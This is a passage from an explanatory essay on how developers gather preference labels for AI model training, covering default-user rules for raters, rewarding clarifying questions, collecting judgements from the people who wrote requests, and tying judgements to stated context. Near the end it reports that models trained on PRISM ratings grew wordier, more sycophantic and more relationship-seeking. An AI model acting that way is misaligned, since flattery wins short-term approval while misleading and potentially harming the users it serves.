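The rule also leaves out where the user lives. Suppose somebody asks whether they can record a phone call without telling the other person. The law differs from place to place, and raters may judge the answers by the law they know. Of the InstructGPT raters who took the survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The warning about "football" and "the president" would stop them from assuming that the user was American, but it wouldn't tell them which law to apply. The age of the user can matter just as much, so the second revision covers both:

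> Don't assume a country. Look for clues such as a currency, a named place or a local institution. If there are none and the answer depends on the country, prefer an answer that states which country it assumes. If the request suggests that the user is under 18, choose the answer that suits someone of that age.

Raters will now mark down an answer that applies one country's law without saying so. Clues about where the user lives can still mislead them, because several countries call their currency the dollar, and a user who mentions Japan may live there or be planning a holiday.

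OpenAI has made a similar exception for age in its rules for models. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

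A rater has less evidence of a user's age than a company that holds account information. A request that seems to come from a child may come from a teacher writing a worksheet or an adult student asking for homework help, and a child's request may contain no sign of age. The tooth fairy question contains none, so a rater who followed the revised rule would assume an adult and could choose the blunt "no" that OpenAI classes as a violation. To avoid this, the developer would have to tell raters to consider everyone who might have sent the request.

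The exceptions can also conflict. A 15-year-old who asks a sophisticated programming question triggers the rules on both expertise and age. Each of the three exceptions can apply or not, which gives eight combinations, and the developer has to decide which exception takes priority in each conflict. Longer guidelines are also harder for raters to remember and easier to misapply.

Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies to find out whether disagreements come from unclear instructions or personal judgement. Clearer wording can help with the first kind. For the second, they warn that overly rigid rules can distort raters' decisions, and they prefer to rely on ideas that most people understand but would struggle to define. "An intelligent adult without specialist knowledge" is probably such an idea, unlike a long list of clues to somebody's nationality.

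The choice of examples in the guidelines matters too. Mowshowitz criticises the new Model Spec because, in many of its added examples, several considerations point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach anyone how to handle a difficult case. By that standard, the patient with the eGFR result would be a better example for raters than the database administrator.

Small changes in wording can alter labels in ways that have nothing to do with the user. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some raters decided whether outfits matched a description, and others decided whether the same outfits broke a dress code based on that description. Raters were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. If a developer changes the default user and also replaces "more useful" with "safer", it won't be able to tell which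 edit affected the labels.

Each revision of the rule also leaves the developer with labels made under the older version. Labels from the first version favour a beginner's answer to the database question, and labels from the second favour an expert's. If the developer trains one reward model on both, the version of the rule becomes hidden context. The developer can easily fix this by recording the version with each label and asking raters to judge the affected comparisons again.

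### Whether agreement means that users are better served

Critics can object that raters agree under such a rule simply because they obey it, as the UCLA coders of television violence obeyed theirs. Kraus and Kroll argue that no set of instructions can fully define a subjective idea without losing touch with how people understand it. Developers can also build in agreement before the work starts through their choice of raters. Ouyang and colleagues chose raters partly by how closely the raters' rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement.

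The objection is correct about what agreement shows, but supporters can reply that a default user gives the developer a definite assumption to check. The developer could ask people who sent such requests how much they knew and what they wanted.

Suppose 1,000 people reply, and the default description fits 700 of them. Of the other 300, 200 found the answer good enough and 100 found it useless. The developer then knows that the default failed at least 10% of these users, and can check whether a different default would fail fewer. A developer could collect real numbers like these. If each rater had imagined a different person, the developer would have no single assumption to compare with the replies.

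The developer can then change the rule. OpenAI reports many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, and its removal of the style guidance shows that it will drop defaults it no longer considers useful. But users can't rely on a default that keeps changing, and OpenAI wants the document to evolve without becoming an "unstable moving target".

This reply is convincing only if the developer does the checking, and checking whether a model follows its rules is not enough. OpenAI released Model Spec Evals with its March 2026 essay. It is a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The company reports that its models comply more closely over time, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. These tests show whether a model behaves as OpenAI intends, but a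 model could pass all of them with a default user who resembles very few of the people it serves.

A default user also hides disagreement that would otherwise warn the developer that a request is underspecified. Raters who follow the rule agree about the cat request, so it looks easy. The developer can still find some of these requests by giving a small sample of comparisons to raters who haven't seen the rule, and then asking real users about the requests on which those raters split.

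Some requests will have no good default. If half of the people who send a request are beginners and half are specialists, and neither group can use the other's answer, any single assumption will be wrong for half of them. The developer then needs the assistant to find out who is asking.

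## The case for rewarding clarifying questions

Users usually know the facts that their requests leave out, so the assistant can ask for them when no default assumption about the user fits. Supporters of this approach want guidelines that let raters prefer a good question to a complete answer. For the cat request, the assistant could ask whether the user has studied any physics, then give the plain explanation or the technical one depending on the reply.

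Assistants seldom ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested several language models on clear and ambiguous questions, and 80–95% of their replies gave only an answer. The models often recognised that a question was ambiguous but answered it anyway. Anthropic's Claude models were the most likely to ask for clarification.

### Why one-turn comparisons favour answers

In an ordinary comparison, raters judge only the assistant's next reply. Suppose one reply explains Schrödinger's cat in a full paragraph and the other asks, "Have you studied any physics?" The paragraph is already useful, but the question would help through the explanation that follows it, which nobody has written yet. To choose the question, the rater has to guess what the user would say and how well the assistant would use that answer.

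Raters have usually also assumed the fact that the request leaves out. A rater who pictures a teenager finds a plain paragraph suitable, so a clarifying question seems like a waste of time. Three raters who picture three different users may all choose an answer over the question, even though their disagreement about the user is a good reason to ask.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants guess what users mean because raters compare replies from only one turn. In May 2024, they asked several assistants who the highest paid football player was. GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, Google's Gemini named the American football quarterback Joe Burrow, and neither asked which sport the user meant. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they offer it as speculation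 and didn't test how often raters reject good questions.

### Labels from two turns

Their solution is to let raters see what a question leads to before they judge it:

1. Several raters read the same request, and each decides what it means.
2. The assistant produces several candidate replies, including clarifying questions and a direct answer.
3. Each rater answers each question according to their own reading of the request.
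4. The assistant uses the rater's reply to write a final answer.
5. Each rater checks whether the final answer is the one they expected. A candidate's score is the share of raters who got the answer they expected.

If a question and a direct answer have the same score, the direct answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions.

Suppose three raters judge replies to the football request. Two have soccer in mind and one has American football.

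| First reply | Soccer rater 1 | Soccer rater 2 | American football rater | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a soccer player | Right | Right | Wrong | 0.67 |
| "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | Right | Right | Right | 1.0 |
| "Do you mean men's or women's football?" | Right | Right | Wrong | 0.67 |

The question about the sport wins. Asking whether the user means men's or women's football doesn't help, because all three raters reply "men's" and the assistant then names a soccer player. That question ties with the direct answer and loses, because ties go to the direct answer. If the request had been "What is the capital of France?", the direct answer and any sensible question would both score 1.0, so the direct answer would win again.

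A good question can also lose if the assistant can't use the reply. If the assistant asked about the sport but then named the wrong player to all three raters, the question would score 0. The same question might therefore get a different label with a more capable assistant.

The method also needs raters who read the request differently. If the guidelines tell every rater to assume a beginner, the plain cat answer scores 1.0 and no clarifying question can score higher. A developer who tells raters to assume a default user for ordinary comparisons would have to drop that instruction when collecting these labels. Even then, raters with similar backgrounds may share a reading that many users don't.

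### A test on short factual questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi designed the procedure for human raters but tested it with simulated ones. They started with questions people had typed into Google and answers other people had already found. When a question had several distinct answers, the researchers treated each as the answer one user wanted. A language model wrote the users' replies during training, and GPT-4 wrote them in the final test.

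The researchers trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. They tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. Of these, 788 had one answer and 1,172 were ambiguous, and the ambiguous ones had an average of 3.7 answers each. The main measure was F1, a score out of 100 that rises when a system gives the expected answers and falls when it gives others.

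| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with an existing reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained with two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained with two-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Using two-turn labels raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over the existing reward model, which was trained on more than 3.8 million one-turn preferences. However, the existing model had not been trained on these questions, so some of the gain may come from training on the task. Both systems also always asked a clarifying question, so the result shows that using two-turn labels leads to better questions, but it doesn't measure how much one-turn raters undervalue questions compared with answers.

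The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. GPT-4 saw the expected answer before it wrote each user's reply. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the rest may still have included hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give. Asking raised F1 with Llama 2 from 25.4 to 38.3 even when the request was unambiguous. The researchers conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer in general, but such hints may explain part of the gain.

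The systems that chose when to ask clarifying questions asked them on 56–61% of the questions. They beat direct answering by about 3 to 4 points but fell well short of the systems that always asked, partly because F1 doesn't penalise extra turns. Zhang, Knox and Choi report that two-turn training improved decisions about when to ask by about 3 points over existing methods. They counted a direct answer as the right decision only when the request was unambiguous and the model's answer was correct.

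The system's decisions about whether to ask matched people's ambiguity labels about 54% of the time with all three models. Asking every time would have scored 60%, because 60% of the questions were ambiguous. A separate model trained only to spot ambiguity did better with Llama 2 and Gemma. These results show that two-turn labels don't teach a model to recognise ambiguity reliably. That isn't necessarily a failure, since there is little point in asking a question if the model can't use the reply.

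### When a question is worth asking

The two-turn method uses the cost of a question only to break ties. A developer could instead give the cost a number. As an illustration, let p be the share of askers whom the best direct answer serves, q the share whom the assistant serves after asking a question, and c the cost of the extra turn. The assistant should ask if:

q − p > c

A penalty of 0.10 for asking means that the developer will put everyone through an extra turn only if more than 10 additional users in every 100 get a good answer. Suppose 95% of users get a good answer after a clarifying question (q = 0.95). If a direct answer serves 67% of users (p = 0.67), asking gains 0.28, so the assistant should ask. If it serves 90%, asking gains only 0.05, so the assistant should answer directly. The decision changes at p = 0.85.

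In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general version that includes how much a good answer is worth. The assistant estimates how much each possible question would improve its final decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the best question if the result is above zero. In their tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. If the 0.90 case above were a diagnosis worth 10 points, asking would gain 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points, which would make a question worthwhile.

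Dong and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse in a guessing game when the penalty per question was high, and at a penalty of 0.20, asking no questions would have been better. The rule relies on the model's own estimates of what the user might want, which were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals.

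All three numbers in the simple rule are difficult to measure. The value of p depends on how many people intend each reading, but Zhang, Knox and Choi gave each distinct answer one simulated user, however rare that reading might be. AmbigQA lists two answers to the question of when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb: 29 August 1949 and 7:00 a.m. With one simulated user for each, giving the date serves only half of them, so asking whether the user wants the date or the time scores higher. If 98% of real askers want the date, the assistant should just give it.

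In practice, q can be lower than it looks. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that training quickly taught a model when to ask, but its final answers remained much less accurate even when it had decided correctly whether to ask. If q falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the gain from asking at p = 0.67 is only 0.08, and the assistant should answer directly. Rewarding questions therefore has limited use unless developers also train the assistant to use the replies.

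The cost c depends on how much people mind getting a question back, and probably varies from question to question. The user can say which sport she means in one word, but asking whether she has high blood pressure before telling her about coffee is more intrusive. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed cost per question is a simplification, and warn that an assistant trying to reduce its uncertainty may ask for sensitive information.

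### Longer tasks and newer models

A short factual question usually needs only one clarification, but a longer task may need several. *CollabLLM* (2025) extends the two-turn idea by simulating the conversation that might follow a reply and scoring the reply on the result. It caps the number of simulated turns to limit computation. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards agents (assistants that carry out tasks) for the timing and content of their questions.

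In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid between one and 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to question a simulated user who knew the full description, and rewarded it according to the share of hidden details it recovered in its final description. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of them before training and 78.2% afterwards. With no questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions, not from better guessing.

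They then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people each looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the model's questions as they wanted. With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The final images also improved about twice as much on an automatic measure of similarity to the photograph, though the improvement was small with either model. The trained model's questions were longer, so participants read and wrote more words in total.

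This is good evidence that skills learned with simulated users carry over to real people, but the task was unusually well suited to clarifying questions. Participants could answer by looking at the photograph, whereas some users don't yet know what they want. The study also compared the trained model only with its untrained version.

The trained models had more trouble judging when to stop. When they chose how many questions to ask the simulated users, they stopped too early, and the share of hidden details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

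Clarifying questions have similar benefits and problems in software tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that letting models question the user improved their performance by up to 74% on programming tasks with incomplete instructions. However, the models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which also studied programming tasks, warns that too many questions waste the user's effort and can fill the model's context with irrelevant information. It also considers whether users can answer the questions.

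Counting questions is a poor way to judge an assistant. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question after 85.6% of vague instructions and, across all instructions, vague or clear, was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. Other methods asked at similar rates to one another but differed considerably in how well they chose when to ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that Meta's Llama 4 Scout usually worked out what the user meant but scored poorly overall because its conversations were too long. A guideline that rewarded every question would encourage such long conversations.

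Some newer tests measure the value of a question more directly. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), each task is a mathematical planning problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan, and no rater has to decide whether a question was worth asking. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has a coding agent question a simulated client before building the software, and scores the questioning separately from the finished program. This lets a developer tell whether a project failed because the agent missed a requirement or because it couldn't write the code.

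More capable models don't necessarily ask more clarifying questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few when given ambiguous questions and set to reason for longer. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to consider whether it had understood the question. The paper also introduces REVOIR, a system that generates several things the user might mean, simulates the conversation that would follow a question, and asks only if that looks better than answering. On simulated cooking tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

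### Replies between an answer and a question

An assistant can also answer and still address the missing information by stating its assumption, covering several readings of the request, or asking a question afterward.

Stating an assumption, as OpenAI's Model Spec has advised, takes only a few words. Answering several readings of a request can serve everyone in a single turn. In the football example, a reply that named the highest paid player in each sport would score 1.0, the same as the clarifying question, and would win the tie because it needs no extra turn. Zhang, Knox and Choi didn't test such replies, but suggest that they may be better when a request has only a few readings.

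Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to answer the different readings of an ambiguous request in a single reply. Given "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should produce one search that applies the budget to both kinds of film and another that applies it only to thrillers. The researchers rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous requests and penalised it for inventing extra readings of clear ones. They set a limit of five readings and suggest that a question may work better for requests with more. Covering several readings also makes replies longer, and a reader who receives two full explanations of Schrödinger's cat has to work out which one to read.

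Answering first and then asking works well when users can easily correct the assistant. Suppose making a correction reduces the value to the user by 0.10, the same as answering a question, and works equally well. With p = 0.67 and q = 0.95, asking first is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Answering first serves 67% of users immediately, and the other 33% get the same 0.85 after correcting the assistant, so the average is about 0.95. Answering first is better because most users never need the extra turn, even though the earlier rule favored asking.

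Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same effect. When simulated users could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting questions and corrections.

This advantage disappears if users don't notice that an answer is wrong for them. If only half of the users who received the wrong answer correct it, answering first is worth 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.81, and asking is better again. A physics student will recognise an explanation that is too simple, but somebody who reads that it's legal to record a phone call has no reason to suspect that the answer applies to another country.

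A guideline could therefore rank replies by the situation:

| Situation | Preferred reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One reading is much more likely, and a mistake would cost little | Answer and state the assumption | For the gold or silver necklace, a short answer that assumes the recipient has no known preference |
| There are a few readings with short answers | Answer each reading | For "What is a transformer?", a sentence each on the electrical device and the type of neural network |
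| Different users need long, different answers, but they would notice a poor fit | Answer the likeliest user, then ask | For the cat request, a plain explanation followed by an offer to go into the physics |
| No useful answer is possible, or users might act on a wrong answer without noticing | Ask first | For recording a phone call, a question about the country |

Raters wouldn't always agree on which row applies. *AQuA* (2026) asked people on Mechanical Turk whether an assistant should answer a question about an image, list the possible answers or ask for clarification. They agreed almost perfectly about clear questions, but sometimes disagreed about whether to list the possibilities or ask. A developer could treat listing and asking as equally good in borderline cases, and use strict preferences only against replies that guess when a mistake would be serious.

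Two-turn labels are harder to collect for the cat request than for the football question because there is no list of expected answers for checking the final explanation. A rater can say she is a physics student, receive the technical explanation and judge whether it would help a physics student. But unless she is one, she is still guessing what such a student would want.

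## The case for letting the person who asked judge the answers

Supporters of author judgement argue that developers should collect preference labels from the people who wrote the requests. A physics student who types the cat request can read both answers and choose the one that helps her, without having to guess what a physics student would want.

The person who wrote a request knows better than another rater what she meant, why she asked and how much she already understood, but she is no better placed to judge whether an answer is true. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had paid workers judge replies to their own messages, and found that the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The student can tell whether she follows an account of the Copenhagen interpretation,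 but she may not notice a mistake in it, so developers still need another way to check accuracy.

### Four ways to collect authors' judgements

Bai and colleagues asked workers to chat with Anthropic's models about any task that involved only text. At each turn the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, typically four per conversation. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but instructed them to consider whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to help "me" or to draw out information that would help later, so a good clarifying question could win. Workers were supposed to reject pointless questions, such as a request for a detailed description of a dog and a cat when the user wanted to know how to introduce them to each other.

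PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings, records much more about each person who wrote a request. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, first asked the 1,500 participants about their background, values and wishes for AI. The participants then wrote their own opening requests and rated up to four models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they described in their own words what an ideal exchange would have looked like. The researchers didn't tell participants what counts as a good answer. They told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which stopped length from influencing the scores but also means PRISM can't show whether someone wanted two sentences or two pages.

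On public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Visitors are unpaid, so many probably bring real tasks, though others come to test the models. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. They suggest that differences in topics, people or incentives may explain the gap. Chatbot Arena's requests lean towards coding and practical tasks, while PRISM's lean towards controversial and cultural questions.

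The fourth method collects preferences inside a product. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two answers to her request and asks which she prefers. She already had her own reason for making the request, and voting takes one click.

| Who judges | Likely purpose of the request | What the judgement records |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers chatting with a model | To give the model something to do | A choice between two replies at each turn, and how strong the preference was |
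| Recruited research participants | To discuss a topic of their choice, sometimes within a set theme | A score for each answer, a survey profile and written comments |
| Visitors to a comparison site | To get help or to test the models | A vote between two models |
| Users of a product | To get help | An occasional click on one of two answers |

### Whether a request written for pay has a purpose

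A paid worker who has to come up with a request may have no use for the answer. Bai and colleagues sent their regular workers a list of ideas, which included pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, requesting a very short or very long reply, and asking why it's important to add machine screws when cooking pasta. Such requests are good tests of a model, but nobody needs an answer to the last one. How workers are paid can also affect how carefully they work. Bai and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations, and paid those on Upwork, a freelancing site, by the hour.

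Recruiters can influence what people ask about, too. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM participants to hold two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict came up more often in the controversial conversations, while recipes, travel and popular culture came up more often in the open ones.

A worker who invents a request still knows what her words meant, which gives her one advantage over an outside rater. If she asks about the highest paid football player, she knows which sport she had in mind. But if she asks about Schrödinger's cat only to fill her quota, she has to guess, much as an outside rater would, how much physics she would want if she cared. Some paid requests do come from real needs. Bai and colleagues' instructions anticipated that workers might describe difficult personal situations, and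 PRISM participants talked about their relationships and job searches. A developer could separate these requests from invented ones by asking workers, after each conversation, whether they would have asked the question anyway.

### How to handle careless votes

Users of a product ask questions for real purposes but have little reason to vote carefully, and some will click on either answer to get back to work. An employer can test hired raters with questions whose answers it already knows, or ask them to judge the same pair of answers twice. But Cai and Li note that a platform can't choose what its users ask or require them to repeat a judgement.

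They propose generating the two answers with two different models, one of which the developer knows to be stronger. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while users who click at random will choose it half the time. Let μ be the rate at which a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model's answer, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention). Then:

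P(user chooses the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

For example, if η = 0.5 and μ = 0.7, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. The chance is the same for a user who judges half of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest.

Different users can produce the same votes. Suppose a user chooses the stronger model's answer 60% of the time. She may be fully attentive but find the two models closely matched on her requests (η = 1, μ = 0.6). Or she may pay attention to only one pair in five, always preferring the stronger model's answer when she does, and choose at random on the rest (η = 0.2, μ = 1). More votes won't distinguish these cases, because the votes depend on η and μ only through η(μ − 1/2), which is 0.1 in both.

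To tell these users apart, the developer needs information about μ from another source. Cai and Li mostly assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it by labelling a few dozen comparisons. An algorithm then estimates how attentiveness varies across users and how attentive each one is, and the developer discards the votes of the least attentive.

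The method works best when one model is much stronger than the other. Over 50 votes, a careful user who chooses the stronger model with probability μ = 0.6 would pick it about 30 times and a random clicker about 25 times, but luck can easily move either count by seven. With μ = 0.98, the counts would be about 49 and 25. However, a wider gap exposes users to more bad answers, and Cai and Li cite earlier research in which too wide a gap made the training less effective.

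The researchers tested the filter on 400 simulated users who each judged about 50 pairs. When a user was paying attention, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was random. They dropped the least attentive 20% of users and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the remaining votes. The trained model beat its starting version on 58–67% of test requests without filtering and 64–73% with it, depending on the data. Across these tests and similar ones with a Llama model, filtering added between 1 and 8 percentage points. When the two answers came from the same model (μ = 0.5), filtering added nothing.

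The results are promising but come with a large caveat, since the reward model that made the careful choices also scored the trained models, and no real users took part. The simulation also gave every attentive user the same idea of a good answer, which removes the main reason for having the person who asked judge the answers. Suppose the stronger model tends to write technical explanations and the developer believes attentive users prefer it 80% of the time (μ = 0.8). A careful beginner who finds the weaker model's plain answers just as useful will choose each model half the time. The formula gives her an η of 0, and the developer throws out her votes as random clicks.

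Cai and Li acknowledge that the method fails if μ can vary freely between users. They suggest estimating μ separately for groups with similar requests, such as doctoral students in mathematics, chemistry and biology. This would protect the beginner only if the developer already knew she was a beginner.

### Using real searchers to choose an artificial judge

Search engines face a similar problem, because short queries often don't reveal what the searcher wants. Companies hire people to label how relevant web pages are to other people's queries, and these raters can misunderstand the query. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who types a query to reach a particular site. If raters don't realise this, they won't give the search engine credit for finding the site, and hiring more raters who make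 the same mistake won't help.

Thomas and colleagues describe a compromise that Microsoft uses for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft collects careful judgements from a limited number of real searchers, mostly employees and contractors doing their normal searches, plus some members of the public. Each record includes the query, a description of what the person needed, and at least two results that the person marked as good, neutral or bad. At the time of the study, the collection contained about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results, in about ten languages. Microsoft then tries different combinations of language models and instructions, and uses the one that agrees best with the searchers as an LLM judge, which labels results in place of human raters on a much larger scale.

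| Who labels the results | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 times as much |
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 times as much |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | One-twentieth |

These are Microsoft's own figures and depend on its contracts and training. But when engineers retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on the judge's labels, relevance improved about as much in one step as it normally would in six months.

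The searchers' judgements are still needed because the language-model judge's labels depend on how its instructions are worded. In a separate test on public search data, Thomas and colleagues rewrote the instructions in 42 ways, and the judge's agreement with human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72. They couldn't tell from the wording which version would do better. Bing's staff also have trained raters recheck a sample of the judge's labels every week.

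The approach may not work as well for chat. The searchers in Microsoft's collection described what they needed, and Thomas and colleagues expect less accurate labels for ordinary queries, which have no description. In the public data, a description and a fuller account of which documents counted as relevant raised kappa by only 0.01 and 0.06, perhaps because the model could fill in the rest from general knowledge, such as what the Hubble telescope achieved. A judge can't use general knowledge to work out which of 1,000 people sent the cat request.

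Microsoft has since had to collect harder examples, because good judges agree so closely with the older ones that their scores no longer show which judge is better. Later research also suggests that language models are better at predicting average preferences than individual ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants to compare four models, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but on individual judgements they agreed with the real participants far less consistently than those participants agreed with themselves.

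### The costs of relying on authors

People who volunteer their judgements may differ from those who don't. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 workers produced 80% of the data. PRISM drew on a far broader group, but its participants skew White, Western and educated, and all speak English. When Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups choose a single model for everyone, a choice made only by men tended to suit other people less well. Among US participants, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three others.

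Privacy is harder to protect when the requests are real. The patient who asks about an eGFR of 58 knows better than any rater which answer helped, but her conversation contains medical information. PRISM's researchers asked participants not to give their names or addresses, replaced their identities with codes and checked for personal details, but they acknowledge that some risk remains. A developer who leaves out sensitive conversations loses many of the requests for which the asker's knowledge matters most.

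Only the person who wrote a request can say what they wanted, so having them judge the answers leaves one rater per comparison. MultiPref used four, which let Zhang and colleagues see where people disagreed. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations but gave up on this as a measure of quality, partly because workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. That figure doesn't show who judged better. Finding out would take an experiment comparing people who wrote the requests with outside raters.

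People who write requests are also hard to reach again. Hired raters can go back over old comparisons when the guidelines change, but an anonymous visitor to a website is gone, and a user who needed a polite email last spring has already sent it. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants after two years, for £12 an hour, but these were only about a third of the original group, and they judged answers to new requests.

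People who know their own purpose can still be swayed by flattery. When the same researchers trained models on the original PRISM ratings, participants preferred these models to a generic one, but the training also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. The researchers warn that people may reward these traits in a short conversation and be harmed by them later.

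Finally, an author's vote doesn't record why they preferred an answer. In PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists, yet people who asked the same thing preferred different answers. Researchers can look for the reason in PRISM's survey profiles. But if a physics student and a teenager send the cat request to an assistant and vote for different answers, a developer who stores only the votes will give the reward model one request with two opposite labels.

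## The case for tying each judgement to a stated context

If a physics student and a teenager vote for different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a developer can store who each voter was along with the vote. The votes then no longer contradict each other, because they show what suits two different readers. Supporters argue that "Which answer is better?" has no single correct reply until somebody specifies who is asking. Developers should therefore tell raters the context or, if nobody knows it, keep all the judgements instead of choosing one winner.

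*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) bases the argument on a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. "The technical answer is better" is non-basic, because one more fact about the user can reverse it. Pitis and colleagues think that raters make non-basic judgements in many comparisons, and perhaps most.

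Specifying a default user also gives raters a context, but it is the same one every time. Varying the context lets the reward model learn how the best answer changes with the user.

### Turning missing facts into questions and answers

Malaviya and colleagues write the context as a short list of follow-up questions with the user's replies, as if the assistant had asked before answering. They produce it in four steps:

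1. Three language models read the request and decide whether it needs context. If it does, each model writes follow-up questions, with a set of possible answers to each.
2. The researchers pick one model's list at random and keep only the questions that all three models consider important.
3. GPT-4o chooses one answer to each question, so that the answers are consistent with one another.
4. Raters see the request, the questions, the chosen answers and two responses. They check each response against each answer, then choose the better response or declare a tie.

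The questions and answer sets must meet five requirements. The examples of failure below are invented, and all concern the request "Is coffee good for you?"

| Requirement | Meaning | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Salient question | It is relevant and important enough to deserve a reply | "What colour is your mug?" |
| Actionable question | The reply would affect how best to answer the request | "When did you first try coffee?" |
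| Realistic answers | A person could plausibly give any of them | "I drink 90 cups a day" |
| Complete answers | They cover enough of the possibilities | "One cup a day" and "two cups a day", with nothing for heavier drinkers |
| Diverse answers | Each would call for a different response | "Two cups a day" and "about two cups a day" |

"Do you have hypertension?" passes both tests for questions. Suppose GPT-4o chooses "Yes" as the answer. One response lists coffee's antioxidants and its effect on alertness as benefits, and the other adds advice for people with high blood pressure. Raters who might have pictured a healthy adult now have a reason to prefer the second response. If GPT-4o had chosen "No", they might have preferred the first because it is shorter. Both labels would be correct, and the stored context would explain why they differ.

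GPT-4o has to choose the answers together because some would contradict each other. For example, a user who never drinks coffee can't also be worried about drinking six cups a day.

The 251 people who judged about three-quarters of the questions important also checked the answer sets, with three reviewers per request. By majority vote, they found 90% of the sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. The models are therefore better at avoiding unrealistic answers than at covering all the likely ones.

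However, the reviewers confirmed only that somebody could realistically give each answer, not how many users would. After filtering, a request had about nine questions on average. If each question had four possible answers, there would be 4⁹, or about 262,000, combinations, and the procedure uses one of them. A developer who wanted labels that represented the assistant's users would need data on who those users are. Malaviya and colleagues also didn't test how the number of questions affects the results, so nine may be more than raters need.

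### Judging for a described person

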